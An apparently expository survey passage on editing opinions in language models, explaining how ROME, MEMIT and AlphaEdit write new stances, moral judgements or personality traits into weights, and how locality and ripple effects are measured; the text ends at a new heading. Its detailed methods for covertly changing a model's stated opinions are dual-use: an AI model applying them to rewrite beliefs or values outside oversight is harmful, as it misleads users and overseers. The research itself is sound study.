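# Locality and ripple effects of editing opinions in language models

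## What model editing promises and what changes when the target is an opinion

Model editing changes a trained language model's answer to a chosen question through a small, targeted intervention, without retraining the model and, ideally, without changing anything else it does. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Whatever it can state about the world is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. Some of this information goes out of date, as when a head of government loses office or a footballer changes clubs, and some was wrong from the start. Researchers developed editing for these cases and tested it on facts, such as the capital of a country or the field a scientist worked in. Since 2022, a smaller body of work has tried the same tools on opinions, where it is much harder to say what an edit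 should leave unchanged.

### The promise, shown on one fact

Editing methods exist because retraining a large model is expensive, according to *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2024). Putting the new information in the prompt costs less, but a model's predictions do not always change to match it (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, 2022). For values, the main alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) argues that this method needs new ratings for every moral shift and combines many values into one reward signal, whereas an edit might change a single judgement "without side effects in other knowledge domains". Ripa and Davies present this most ambitious promise of editing as something to test.

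An edit has three parts: a subject, a relation and a target. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of changing the footballer Lionel Messi's team from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. Messi is the subject, the team he plays for is the relation, and Inter Miami is the target.

Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit, here which team Messi plays for. Generalization is how often it still gives that answer when the question is reworded, for example to ask which club has Messi under contract. Locality, which many papers call specificity, is how well the edit preserves answers that should not change, such as who Messi's mother is or which clubs other players belong to. A ripple effect is a change in a related answer that ought to follow from the edit, whether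 or not the model makes it. For example, if Messi plays in Miami, he also plays in a different league and probably lives in a different country.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, state the aim as a rule with two cases. Let $f$ be the original model, $f_e$ the edited one, $x_e$ the question used for the edit and $y_e$ the new answer. The scope of the edit is the set of questions whose answers it ought to change. Then:

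- $f_e(x) = y_e$ for every question $x$ inside the scope, including $x_e$ itself;
- $f_e(x) = f(x)$ for every question $x$ outside it.

Researchers still set the problem up this way. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), for example, uses the same triple and the same division of questions. But the first line really only fits rewordings, because a well-edited model asked for Messi's league should not reply "Inter Miami". Cohen and colleagues therefore define the ripple effect separately, as the set of facts the model has to add, change or delete to reflect the world after the edit. The size of that set varies a great deal. Giving the musician Prince another sibling changes few other facts, while moving Rome from Italy to France changes the country of the Colosseum, the language of the city and many other facts.

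### Too little and too much

An edit can go wrong by failing to change answers that should have changed with it, or by changing answers that should have stayed the same, which is called spillover.

A single edit can miss some questions about its subject and also change answers about other people. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) compared several methods of editing the model GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. One method, MEND, trains a second network to propose the weight change. After the MEND edit, the model put Curie in medicine or in physics depending on how the question was worded. It also described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a medical scientist.

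Across 2,000 such edits to a larger model, GPT-J, reducing one failure through fine-tuning made the other worse. Plain fine-tuning of one layer (ordinary further training on the new answer) made the new answer more likely than the old one in 100% of cases and in 96.6% of rewordings. But on questions about neighbouring subjects, the correct answer was still the more likely one in only 10.3% of cases, down from 83.0% before editing. Capping how far the weights could move raised that figure to 78.6% but lowered success on rewordings to 47.9%. ROME, the method Meng and colleagues introduced, did well on both measures, which is a large part of why it became a standard tool.

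Rewordings are an easy test, however. The forum post *But is it really in Rome*, which examines ROME's limits, repeats a well-known demonstration in which a model edited to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome put the tower across from St Peter's Basilica. This looks like a ripple effect that occurred without a separate edit. Yao and colleagues measured how often such effects occur in GPT-J. ROME edits carried over to 94.9% of rewordings in a standard question-answering set, but to only 50.9% of questions that needed one further step of inference. Edits made with MEMIT, a relative of ROME that makes many edits at once, carried over to 52.7% of the inference questions.

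These models are small by present standards, but the gap has not closed. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply facts had been implanted, partly by checking whether they carry over to related contexts. They found that this kind of mechanistic editing fails to implant facts deeply. Fine-tuning on many synthetic documents that all presuppose the new fact often succeeds, but the result is brittle when the fact contradicts basic knowledge about the world.

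### Four things that go by the name of opinion

Papers on editing opinions have four different targets in view, and the edits are not built alike.

A public figure's documented stance is the kind of opinion closest to an ordinary fact, because anyone can check it against speeches and votes. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls such a stance a "factual opinion" and replaces the usual triple of subject, relation and object with a figure, an issue and an opinion. One of its edits changes Donald Trump's position on higher taxes on the wealthy from "opposes" to "supports". Trump is the subject, and the issue is part of the relation. A stance still differs from a fact like a birthplace because it depends on a record of what the person has said and done. Cao and colleagues observed that models answer a plain factual question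 in a few words but tend to support a stance with evidence, even when the question doesn't ask for it.

Moral judgements have no such record behind them. Ripa and Davies write each one as an action, a verb phrase and a judgement, with the action as subject. One edit changes what "cheating on an exam" illustrates from dishonesty to creativity, and another changes what "confessing to a mistake" demonstrates from accountability to self-incrimination. Messi has only one club at a time, so a new answer rules out the old one, but cheating on an exam can be both creative and dishonest. A model that still called the cheating dishonest in another context would not be contradicting itself.

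When an edit targets the model's own opinion, the subject of the edit is the topic of that opinion. Mitchell and colleagues edited a small chatbot by specifying a topic and a sentiment, using a method that stores edits outside the weights. The chatbot called vaccines bad and untrustworthy before an edit towards positive sentiment, and great afterwards. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Personality for Large Language Models*, used a personality trait instead of a sentiment. Asked about the French town of Arras, a model edited towards extraversion should recommend a visit, and one edited towards neuroticism should remark that even beautiful places do not always bring happiness. The edit does not mention the model as the holder of the view, and "Arras, neuroticism" does not show whether the change is to the model's temperament or only to its taste in towns.

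The subject of a stereotype is a social group. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing*, write one as "man", "is good at", "math". A stereotype has no obvious correct replacement, so they pair the statement with a counterpart that has the opposite group or the opposite attribute, and narrow the gap between the probabilities the model gives the two instead of installing a new answer. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, start from pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and raise the likelihood of the milder one. Their target is everything after the group's name, about ten tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with one or two in a typical factual edit. Both teams also want the model to keep its unrelated knowledge, which for Chen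 and colleagues includes ordinary knowledge about the same group.

### Why nobody agrees on the scope

When an edit changes a fact, other facts mostly determine its scope. If Messi plays for Inter Miami, and Inter Miami plays in a certain league, then Messi plays in that league. Mitchell and colleagues similarly define scope as the inputs whose true answer the edit affects, but they concede that the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous". They therefore use a dataset to specify which inputs are in scope.

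When an edit targets an opinion rather than a fact, it is often unclear what else should change, even in typical cases. Suppose an edit changes the stance a model attributes to a politician, or the model's own stance, from supporting strict gun control to opposing it. This doesn't entail a change in the view on policing, but the reasons behind the new stance might support one. Someone who opposes gun control because they distrust the state has grounds to be wary of police powers, while someone who opposes it because they fear crime may well want more police. A shared value such as liberty or order might also connect the two views, but how strongly depends on how the person ranks it against other values.

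Editing one opinion could also change others through statistical association alone, even where no reason connects them. In training text, people who hold one position tend to hold a predictable set of others. Something like this happens with biographical facts. Halevy and colleagues found that editing a person's gender, birthplace or citizenship damaged the model's answers about unrelated properties, such as the person's field of work.

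Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that the difficulty is much older than language models, because editing is an instance of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should fit new information into its existing beliefs. Under the classical answer, the AGM theory of 1985 (named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson), an agent facing a contradiction should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value. Philosophers have never agreed on how to identify those beliefs. Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems that editing either inherits from belief revision or adds to it. They had facts in mind, but several of the problems are more serious for opinions.

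One problem is that the right conclusion from new information depends on background beliefs, so two agents can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence, as in the case of guns and policing. Another is that an edit can fit many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else. A left-leaning politician who turns out to oppose a wealth tax might have moved right on economic policy in general or might be making a single exception, and the edit doesn't specify which. Edits also come as a bare question and answer, with no source or argument, and for an opinion, the argument is what would settle what else should change.

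Asking people to label an edit's consequences does not solve the problem. Hase and colleagues point out that when human judgements of how far one claim supports another split into two camps, a majority vote or an average represents them badly. Political questions seem likely to split people this way. It is also unclear whose belief an edit changes. On one account, a model trained on many authors has no beliefs of its own and simulates whichever speaker the context suggests. An edit to a senator's stance specifies whose opinion should change, but an edit to "the model's view of vaccines" may affect some simulated speakers and not others.

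Hase and colleagues built a test case in which the right answer is known. They trained a small language model on an artificial corpus in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where a person studied affects their probable occupation. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to compute what a rational agent would conclude after each edit. Every edit succeeded, and answers about other people barely changed. But when editing where a person studied should have changed their most likely occupation, the edited model's answer matched the Bayesian model's only 1% of the time.

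By the experiment's standard, an edited model should also update its estimates of anything statistically related to the edit, which is awkward when the edit changes an opinion. If views on guns and policing are correlated in the data, a model that has learned a politician's new stance on guns should revise its estimate of that politician's stance on policing. A locality test would count this correct inference as spillover.

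A good reply, for some cases, is that a prominent politician's position on policing has its own evidence in votes and speeches, whereas occupation in the artificial world depends on nothing about the person except schooling. An agent who already has strong direct evidence on policing learns little about it from a surprise about the politician's position on guns. The reply is weaker for obscure figures, whose views one mostly infers from their party. It hardly applies to moral judgements or to the model's own views, because there is no separate record that would keep the answer to a related question from changing.

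Whether the spread of an edit counts as damage also depends on the edit's purpose. Mao and colleagues stipulate that only the edited topic is in scope, so a changed opinion of a second town counts as damage. Yan and colleagues found that edits against racial stereotypes also reduced some stereotypes about professions, and they reported this as a success. The two papers judge much the same kind of spread differently, and each judgment is correct given what the paper set out to do.

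Comparing experiments across all four kinds of opinion still requires a fixed standard for what an edit should change. Under the working standard, the edit should carry over to rewordings of the edited question and to the reasons the model states for its answer, since a model that supports its new stance with evidence for the old one has not really changed its opinion. The model's stances on other issues should stay the same, as should the stances it attributes to other people. For moral judgements, this means preserving verdicts on other actions, and for stereotypes, preserving whatever else the model can correctly state about the group.

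This convention counts some changes as spillover even though a thoughtful person would endorse them, such as a shift on policing that follows from a shared reason. It is also a poor measure of debiasing edits that are meant to spread. But researchers can apply it without first deciding what a coherent set of political or moral views looks like.

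## How ROME and MEMIT write an opinion into the weights

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) change a model by solving an equation for a new weight matrix. Because the equation is explicit, one can work out which other answers an edit is likely to disturb before running any experiment. This is especially useful for opinions, because both methods use the subject to find where to edit, and one politician is the subject of many stances.

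### A layer that works as a lookup table

A GPT-type language model reads text as a sequence of tokens and keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. The hidden states pass through a few dozen layers. In each layer, an attention step copies information from earlier tokens to the current token, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the hidden state. A token's hidden state therefore depends only on that token and the ones before it.

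The feed-forward step multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, $W$. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a store of key-value pairs, where the input vector $k$ is the key and the output vector $Wk$ is the value. For a fact about Lionel Messi, the key is the input to $W$ at the last token of his name, and the value is what the layer adds to the model's representation of him at that token. Attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer.

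Meng and colleagues chose the subject's last token based on an experiment they call causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual statements, added random noise to the subject's name, and then restored individual internal states to see which ones brought the right answer back. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in a single middle layer recovered 8.7 of those points, and most of this effect came from feed-forward steps, not attention.

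Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested 652 facts known to GPT-J and found that tracing where a fact is stored does not help in choosing which layer to edit. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well ROME edits worked, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to edit. ROME can therefore override a fact at a layer other than the one where tracing locates it. For moral judgements, Ripa and Davies skip tracing and edit a default layer.

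### ROME in three steps

ROME first computes the key for the subject, $k_*$. The key varies with the text before the name, so Meng and colleagues have the model generate 50 short random passages, place the name after each one, and average the resulting keys. Researchers who edit opinions must decide what counts as the subject. Ripa and Davies take the key at the last token of the action phrase, such as "cheating on an exam". *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) takes it at the word "I".

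The next step is to find a value vector, $v_*$, that produces the new answer. All weights stay fixed while a gradient search looks for a vector $z$ to put in place of the layer's output at the subject's last token. The search minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_z[x \mid p'] \,\|\, P[x \mid p']\right).$$

Here $p$ is the question used for the edit, $o^*$ is the target, the $x_j$ are the random passages, and $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place. The first term rewards a high probability for the target. The second term penalizes any difference between the model's predictions with and without $z$ for a prompt $p'$ of the form "Messi is a", so that the model still predicts that Messi is a footballer. The objective includes nothing else about the subject, so if the edit changes a politician's stance on gun control,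 neither term covers the politician's other stances or the reasons for the new one.

Finally, ROME writes the pair into $W$. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer already stores and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that fits the old pairs as closely as possible while returning $v_*$ exactly for $k_*$:

$$\text{minimize } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*.$$

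The derivation assumes that training has already made $W$ the best fit to the old pairs, which means that $WKK^T = VK^T$. The constraint adds one term, so the new matrix satisfies $\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$ for some vector $\Lambda$. Subtracting one equation from the other and writing $C$ for $KK^T$ gives $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ and choosing $\Lambda$ so that the constraint holds gives the update:

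$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning it is one column vector times one row vector. Nobody can list all the keys a layer stores, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$, the uncentered covariance of ordinary keys, from a sample of Wikipedia text. $C$ measures how large ordinary keys tend to be in each direction.

### How much of the change reaches another key

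The update changes $W$ for every input, including inputs that have nothing to do with the edit. Suppose another subject has the key $k'$. Its value was $Wk'$ before the edit, and afterward it has changed by

$$\hat{W}k' - Wk' = (v_* - Wk_*) \cdot \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k'}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The first factor is the full change the edit makes at its own key, $k_*$. The second is the fraction of that change that reaches $k'$. This fraction is 1 when $k'$ equals $k_*$ and 0 when the two keys do not overlap, with overlap measured using $C$.

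A two-dimensional example shows what $C$ does. Let $k_* = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $k' = (0, 1)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, so that ordinary keys extend equally in both directions, the numerator is $0.8$ and the denominator is $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, so $k'$ receives 0.80 of the change. If $C$ is instead the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4, so that ordinary keys are large mostly along the second axis, the numerator falls to $0.8/4 = 0.2$ and the denominator to $0.36 + 0.64/4 = 0.52$, so $k'$ receives about 0.38. ROME gives less weight to overlap along the second axis because many keys share that direction.

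This protection shifts the leak from directions that are common in ordinary text toward rare ones. A key at $(1, 0)$, along the axis that ordinary keys use less, would receive 0.60 of the change with the identity matrix but $0.6/0.52$, or about 1.15, with the other $C$, which is more than the edited key itself receives. Two subjects that share an unusual feature could therefore still affect each other strongly.

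Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the same coefficient and measured it between pairs of facts in several model families, including GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama 3. In every layer they examined, most values were very close to zero, but the distribution had heavy tails. An edit therefore leaves most other facts nearly unchanged but strongly affects a few. The values were closer to zero in larger models. Hu and colleagues attribute the overlap to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so cannot give each its own direction.

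### Many edits at once: MEMIT

ROME's exact constraint handles one pair at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). It gives up exactness so that it can write thousands of pairs together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of one objective, preserving old pairs while memorizing new ones. ROME imposes the new pair as an equality constraint, while MEMIT minimizes the squared error over old and new pairs together.

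With the new keys as columns of $K_1$ and the required changes in value as columns of $R$, the solution is

$$\Delta = RK_1^T\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^T\right)^{-1},$$

where $\Delta$ is the matrix added to $W$, and $C_0$ is the average of $kk^T$ over ordinary keys, multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old pairs count. Meng and colleagues typically set it at 15,000.

For a single edit with required change $r$, the formula reduces to

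$$\Delta = \frac{r\,k_*^T C_0^{-1}}{1 + k_*^T C_0^{-1} k_*}.$$

Because of the 1 in the denominator, the edited key gets slightly less than the full change. But the change at another key divided by the change at the edited key is still exactly the fraction derived for ROME.

MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the hidden state that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies about a sixth of the change needed to reach that state. MEMIT recomputes what is still missing, layer 4 supplies about a fifth of that, and so on until layer 8 supplies whatever remains. A different subject has a different key in each layer, so it picks up a different fraction of each layer's change.

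After MEMIT made 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 98.9% of cases and in 88.6% of rewordings. The edits came from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts built to test ROME. Locality on neighbouring subjects fell from 83.5% before editing to 73.7%. When ROME made the same 10,000 edits one after another, all three scores were about 50%, the same as guessing between the old and new answers. ROME did well up to 10 edits and began to deteriorate at 32.

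### Keeping edits away from stored keys: AlphaEdit

MEMIT has to trade the accuracy of new pairs against the preservation of old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid this trade-off. They collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions along which these keys have almost no component, namely the eigenvectors of the keys' covariance matrix whose eigenvalues fall below a small cut-off. A projection matrix $P$ then confines every update $\Delta$ to those directions. If $K_0$ is the matrix of collected keys, then $\Delta K_0 \approx 0$, with a small error due to the cut-off, so the layer returns almost the same values for these keys as before.

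The resulting formula looks much like MEMIT's:

$$\Delta = RK_1^TP\left(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I\right)^{-1},$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. For the first edit to a model, it implies that another key $k'$ receives $k_*^TPk' / k_*^TPk_*$ of the change at the edited key. In other words, $P$ takes the place of $C^{-1}$. In the two-dimensional example, if all the preserved keys lay along the second axis, the key $(0, 1)$ would receive nothing at all.

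But a question whose key equals $k_*$ still receives the entire change, because the fraction is then 1 whatever $P$ is. Adding the politician's other stances to the preserved set cannot prevent this when they share the edited stance's key, because the projection would then remove $k_*$ itself and leave no edit to make.

### What happens as edits accumulate

Each edit slightly disturbs the values stored for other keys. Hu and colleagues show that over a series of edits, the value for any key shifts by the sum of the changes, each multiplied by its own fraction. Early edits degrade more than late ones because more updates follow them. This fits the results in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) for edits made one at a time. Scores on neighbouring subjects declined continuously under both ROME and MEMIT, and ROME lost almost three times as many earlier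 edits as MEMIT.

ROME also had a more abrupt problem, in which a single edit could reduce a model to repeating one word. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced this to the published code. ROME's derivation uses the averaged key $k_*$ throughout, but the code used the key of the bare prompt, $k_o$, in some places:

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,k_*^TC^{-1}}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_o}.$$

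The denominator of the correct formula measures the overlap of a key with itself, which is always positive. In the original code, it measures the overlap between two different keys, so if they overlap very little, the denominator is close to zero and the update becomes enormous. The repaired version, r-ROME, prevents the resulting sudden collapse by using the averaged key everywhere. After 5,000 successive edits with r-ROME, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 97.9% of cases, compared with 62.4% for the original code. Locality was still only 59.5%, against 80.6% when r-ROME made each edit separately in a fresh copy of the model, so successive edits still gradually damage the model.

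The damage also extends beyond facts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tested edited models on general knowledge, arithmetic, reasoning and safety. With most methods, Llama 2 7B kept its abilities for fewer than about 20 successive edits. After 10,000 successive edits, models edited with ROME or MEMIT returned empty strings or random characters. MEMIT had handled 10,000 edits well when it made them all at once, so making edits one after another is much more harmful.

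AlphaEdit keeps working through considerably more edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed its main scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, where a score of 50 on any measure is no better than chance.

| Method | Successive edits | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Locality (%) | Reported by |
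|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | Fang and colleagues |
| ROME | 2,000 | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 | Fang and colleagues |
| MEMIT | 2,000 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | Fang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | 2,000 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | Fang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | 2,000 | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 | Suresh and Hariharan |
| AlphaEdit | 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.7 | 49.5 | Suresh and Hariharan |
| AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 52.9 | Suresh and Hariharan |

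Even at 2,000 edits, locality had fallen by about 20 points. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the sampled keys, which may not include the neighbouring subjects in CounterFact. At 5,000 edits, all four models in this test had fallen to about 50%, but GPT-J was back at 97.8% by 10,000, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether this was a real recovery or a flaw in the evaluation. The evidence on general abilities is clearer. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits, and its refusals of unsafe requests became less well calibrated after about 5,000.

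The method also failed on some newer models at 2,000 edits. Efficacy was 99.8% on Qwen2.5 3B but below 50% on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the architecture caused both failures. Gemma 2, for example, rescales the output of the feed-forward step before adding it to the hidden state, whereas the formulas assume that the change is added without rescaling.

### The name comes before the issue

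Few people would want to edit thousands of opinions in one model, so accumulated damage may matter less for opinions than the leak from a single edit. In the question "What is Harris's opinion on gun control?", about the American politician Kamala Harris, the model's input up to the last token of her name is "What is Harris", which doesn't include the issue. The key is therefore identical whether the question goes on to gun control, trade or abortion, so the fraction is exactly 1, and a question about any other issue in this form receives the whole change. The questions that Cao and colleagues use to edit politicians' stances also name the politician before the issue, as in "What is Donald Trump's opinion on 'Higher taxes on the wealthy'?"

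Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, provide direct evidence that edits to one subject share a key. They built two sets of 100 false facts with the same relations and targets, one entirely about a person named John Smith and the other with a different subject for each fact. When sentences had the same subject, the measured distance between their keys was zero. MEMIT then had to make one key return several different values, which no matrix can do. For same-subject edits, its success rate fell sharply with as few as two edits in a batch and was below 50% with ten. With 100 edits in a batch, in Llama 3 8B, it succeeded on 38% of the John Smith facts and 99% of the facts about different people. Ordinary fine-tuning, which does not use keys, did about equally well on both sets.

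Standard tests rarely reveal this problem because they seldom edit the same subject twice. CounterFact, for example, has 21,919 records covering 20,391 different subjects. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) likewise warns that editing only one relation per subject can hide disturbances among facts about the same subject.

Editing Messi's club does not destroy everything else the model can state about him, even if every fact about him shares one key, mainly because a value vector has room for many properties and later layers can select among them. Attention at the end of the question has access to the relation, so it can pick out the part of the vector that concerns clubs. Dong and colleagues' remedy relies on this by searching for a single value that produces all the new answers for a subject. Its success rate stayed above 90% at batch sizes where MEMIT's had fallen to about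 50%. At 100 edits it was only 71% on Llama 3 8B, so one vector can serve many relations, but not an unlimited number.

The type of answer also protects facts. "Inter Miami" is not a plausible reply to a question about Messi's mother, so even a strong push toward those words may have little effect there. Both kinds of protection look weaker for stances. The wording of the relation changes only in the issue it names, and "supports" or "opposes" is a suitable reply for any issue. Cao and colleagues excluded neutral positions from their data, so every edit turns one of these two answers into the other. The search for $v_*$ only has to make "opposes" likely for gun control. A vector that makes Harris oppose everything would do that, and the objective doesn't penalize it.

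This inference from the formula could fail, because the formula gives the exact change at the edited layer but doesn't determine what later layers do with it. The search might find a vector that affects the answer only when the question mentions guns. The model may also retrieve some stances while processing the issue, which comes after the name, and this could outweigh the edit. A well-documented position should be harder to overturn than one the model was barely inclined to report.

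Still, the argument leads to testable predictions. The strongest is that editing one of a person's stances from "supports" to "opposes" should also push the model's answers about that person's other stances toward "opposes". Issues that the person already opposed would show no change, so a test that included many of them would underestimate the spread. Successive edits to one person should also interfere with each other. ROME forces the layer to return the newest $v_*$ for the shared key, so an earlier stance edit survives only to the extent that the newest vector still contains it.

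By the same argument, an edit should also spread, more weakly, to similar subjects, whose keys partly overlap with the edited one. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, looked for the source of this overlap in the keys of 10,000 entities and found directions that are active for nearly all of them. They suggest that these directions carry general features, such as being a proper noun. Removing them from the key before the edit, and limiting the change in value more tightly, gave much better locality than AlphaEdit. Politicians probably also share features such as an office or a party, so an edit to one senator should affect other senators more than it affects footballers. For moral judgements, the similar subjects would be similar actions, such as cheating on an exam and cheating on a test. An edit keyed to the word "I" could spread very widely within that one subject, because "I" is the subject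 of almost everything a chatbot states about itself.

Finally, an edit will probably often fail when a question refers to the subject in other words. "The former vice president" has a different key from "Harris" and will receive only part of the change. High generalization scores on CounterFact do not rule this out, because its rewordings always keep the subject's exact name. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) argues that when several edits share a subject, $C$ makes them carry over less well to rewordings, because the term that protects other keys also distorts the update.

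Text before the name can have a similar effect. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) examined facts that had caused models to collapse when edited with ROME. Editing them with averaged keys kept the models stable, but the models mostly failed to give the new answers when no text came before the test question. Adding one of the random passages used for the edit brought efficacy to 100%, although success on rewordings was only 17% in GPT-2 XL and 33% in GPT-J. These were unusually difficult cases, and averaging the key over many passages is meant to prevent the problem. But the result suggests that the edit might work differently on "On gun control, what does Harris think?" than on the question used to make it, because the issue comes before the name and can change the key. That could limit the spread to other issues but also weaken the edit on gun control.

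The edit should fail more completely when the question is reversed. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in one direction only, so a model edited to place a landmark in a city needs a second edit before it will name the landmark when asked about the city. By the same reasoning, a model edited to say that Harris opposes gun control could still leave her out when asked which politicians oppose it. Her name does not appear in the question, so the model does not produce the edited key before it has to choose whom to name.

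## How locality and ripple effects are measured, and what the scores miss for opinions

The equations behind ROME and MEMIT suggest that editing one of a person's stances will also affect that person's other stances. Testing this requires questions whose answers should stay the same, questions whose answers should change, and a rule for scoring the model's answers. Researchers who edit opinions have largely taken these from tests built for facts, where answers are short and a database can supply related facts.

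### Neighbours that share the old answer

CounterFact measures locality by testing the edited model on other subjects that share the edited subject's original answer. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson et al., 2023) gives the example of an edit that changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. CounterFact then tests the model on other native French speakers with prompts to complete, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". The model passes if it gives "French" a higher probability than "English". The locality score is the percentage of these prompts it passes.

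This choice of neighbours makes sense because a leak would push other people's answers toward English, which is visible only for people whose answer wasn't already English. For an edit that changes Kamala Harris from a supporter to an opponent of gun control, the neighbours would be other politicians who support gun control.

CounterFact can still miss an edit's unintended effects, because its locality prompts never mention the edited subject and its score compares the probabilities of only two words. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues showed this by using ROME to edit a small model, GPT-2 Medium, to place the Louvre in Rome. When the text first mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". It also gave higher scores to related words such as "Vatican", which comparing only "Paris" and "Rome" would miss.

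Their own test, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. The prompt then begins with the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, and the model has to complete the sentence about Montesquieu that follows. The table gives locality scores after single edits.

| Model | Edit | CounterFact (%) | CounterFact+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 78 | 52 |
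| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J | None | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79 | 33 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited models also did worse on CounterFact+, possibly because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. Edited models should therefore be compared with unedited ones on the same test. After a ROME edit, GPT-J scored 4 points lower than the unedited model on CounterFact and 30 points lower on CounterFact+. After a MEMIT edit, the drops were 1 point and 23 points. In GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning with a limit on how far the weights could move had the worst locality on CounterFact and the best on CounterFact+. Interpreting the near-zero neighbourhood scores that Ripa and Davies report for moral judgements also requires the unedited model's score.

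These are old results on small models, but the likely cause is not specific to them. If Darrieux's name appears earlier in the text, later layers can copy its edited value to the end of the sentence about Montesquieu, even if the two names' keys hardly overlap. Opinions may be especially prone to this effect because people often discuss them by comparison. An article about a gun bill might name a dozen senators, and one edited name could affect the positions the model attributes to the others.

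To detect changes in words other than the old and new answers, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also compare the full next-word predictions of the unedited model, $P$, and the edited model, $P^*$:

$$\sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}.$$

The sum runs over all words $w$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they diverge. In GPT-J, putting the edited statement in front of the prompt multiplied the sum by about 5 for ROME, more than 10 for MEMIT, and 1.6 for fine-tuning. Mao and colleagues use a related measure, drawdown, for topics outside a personality edit.

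### Six tests around one subject

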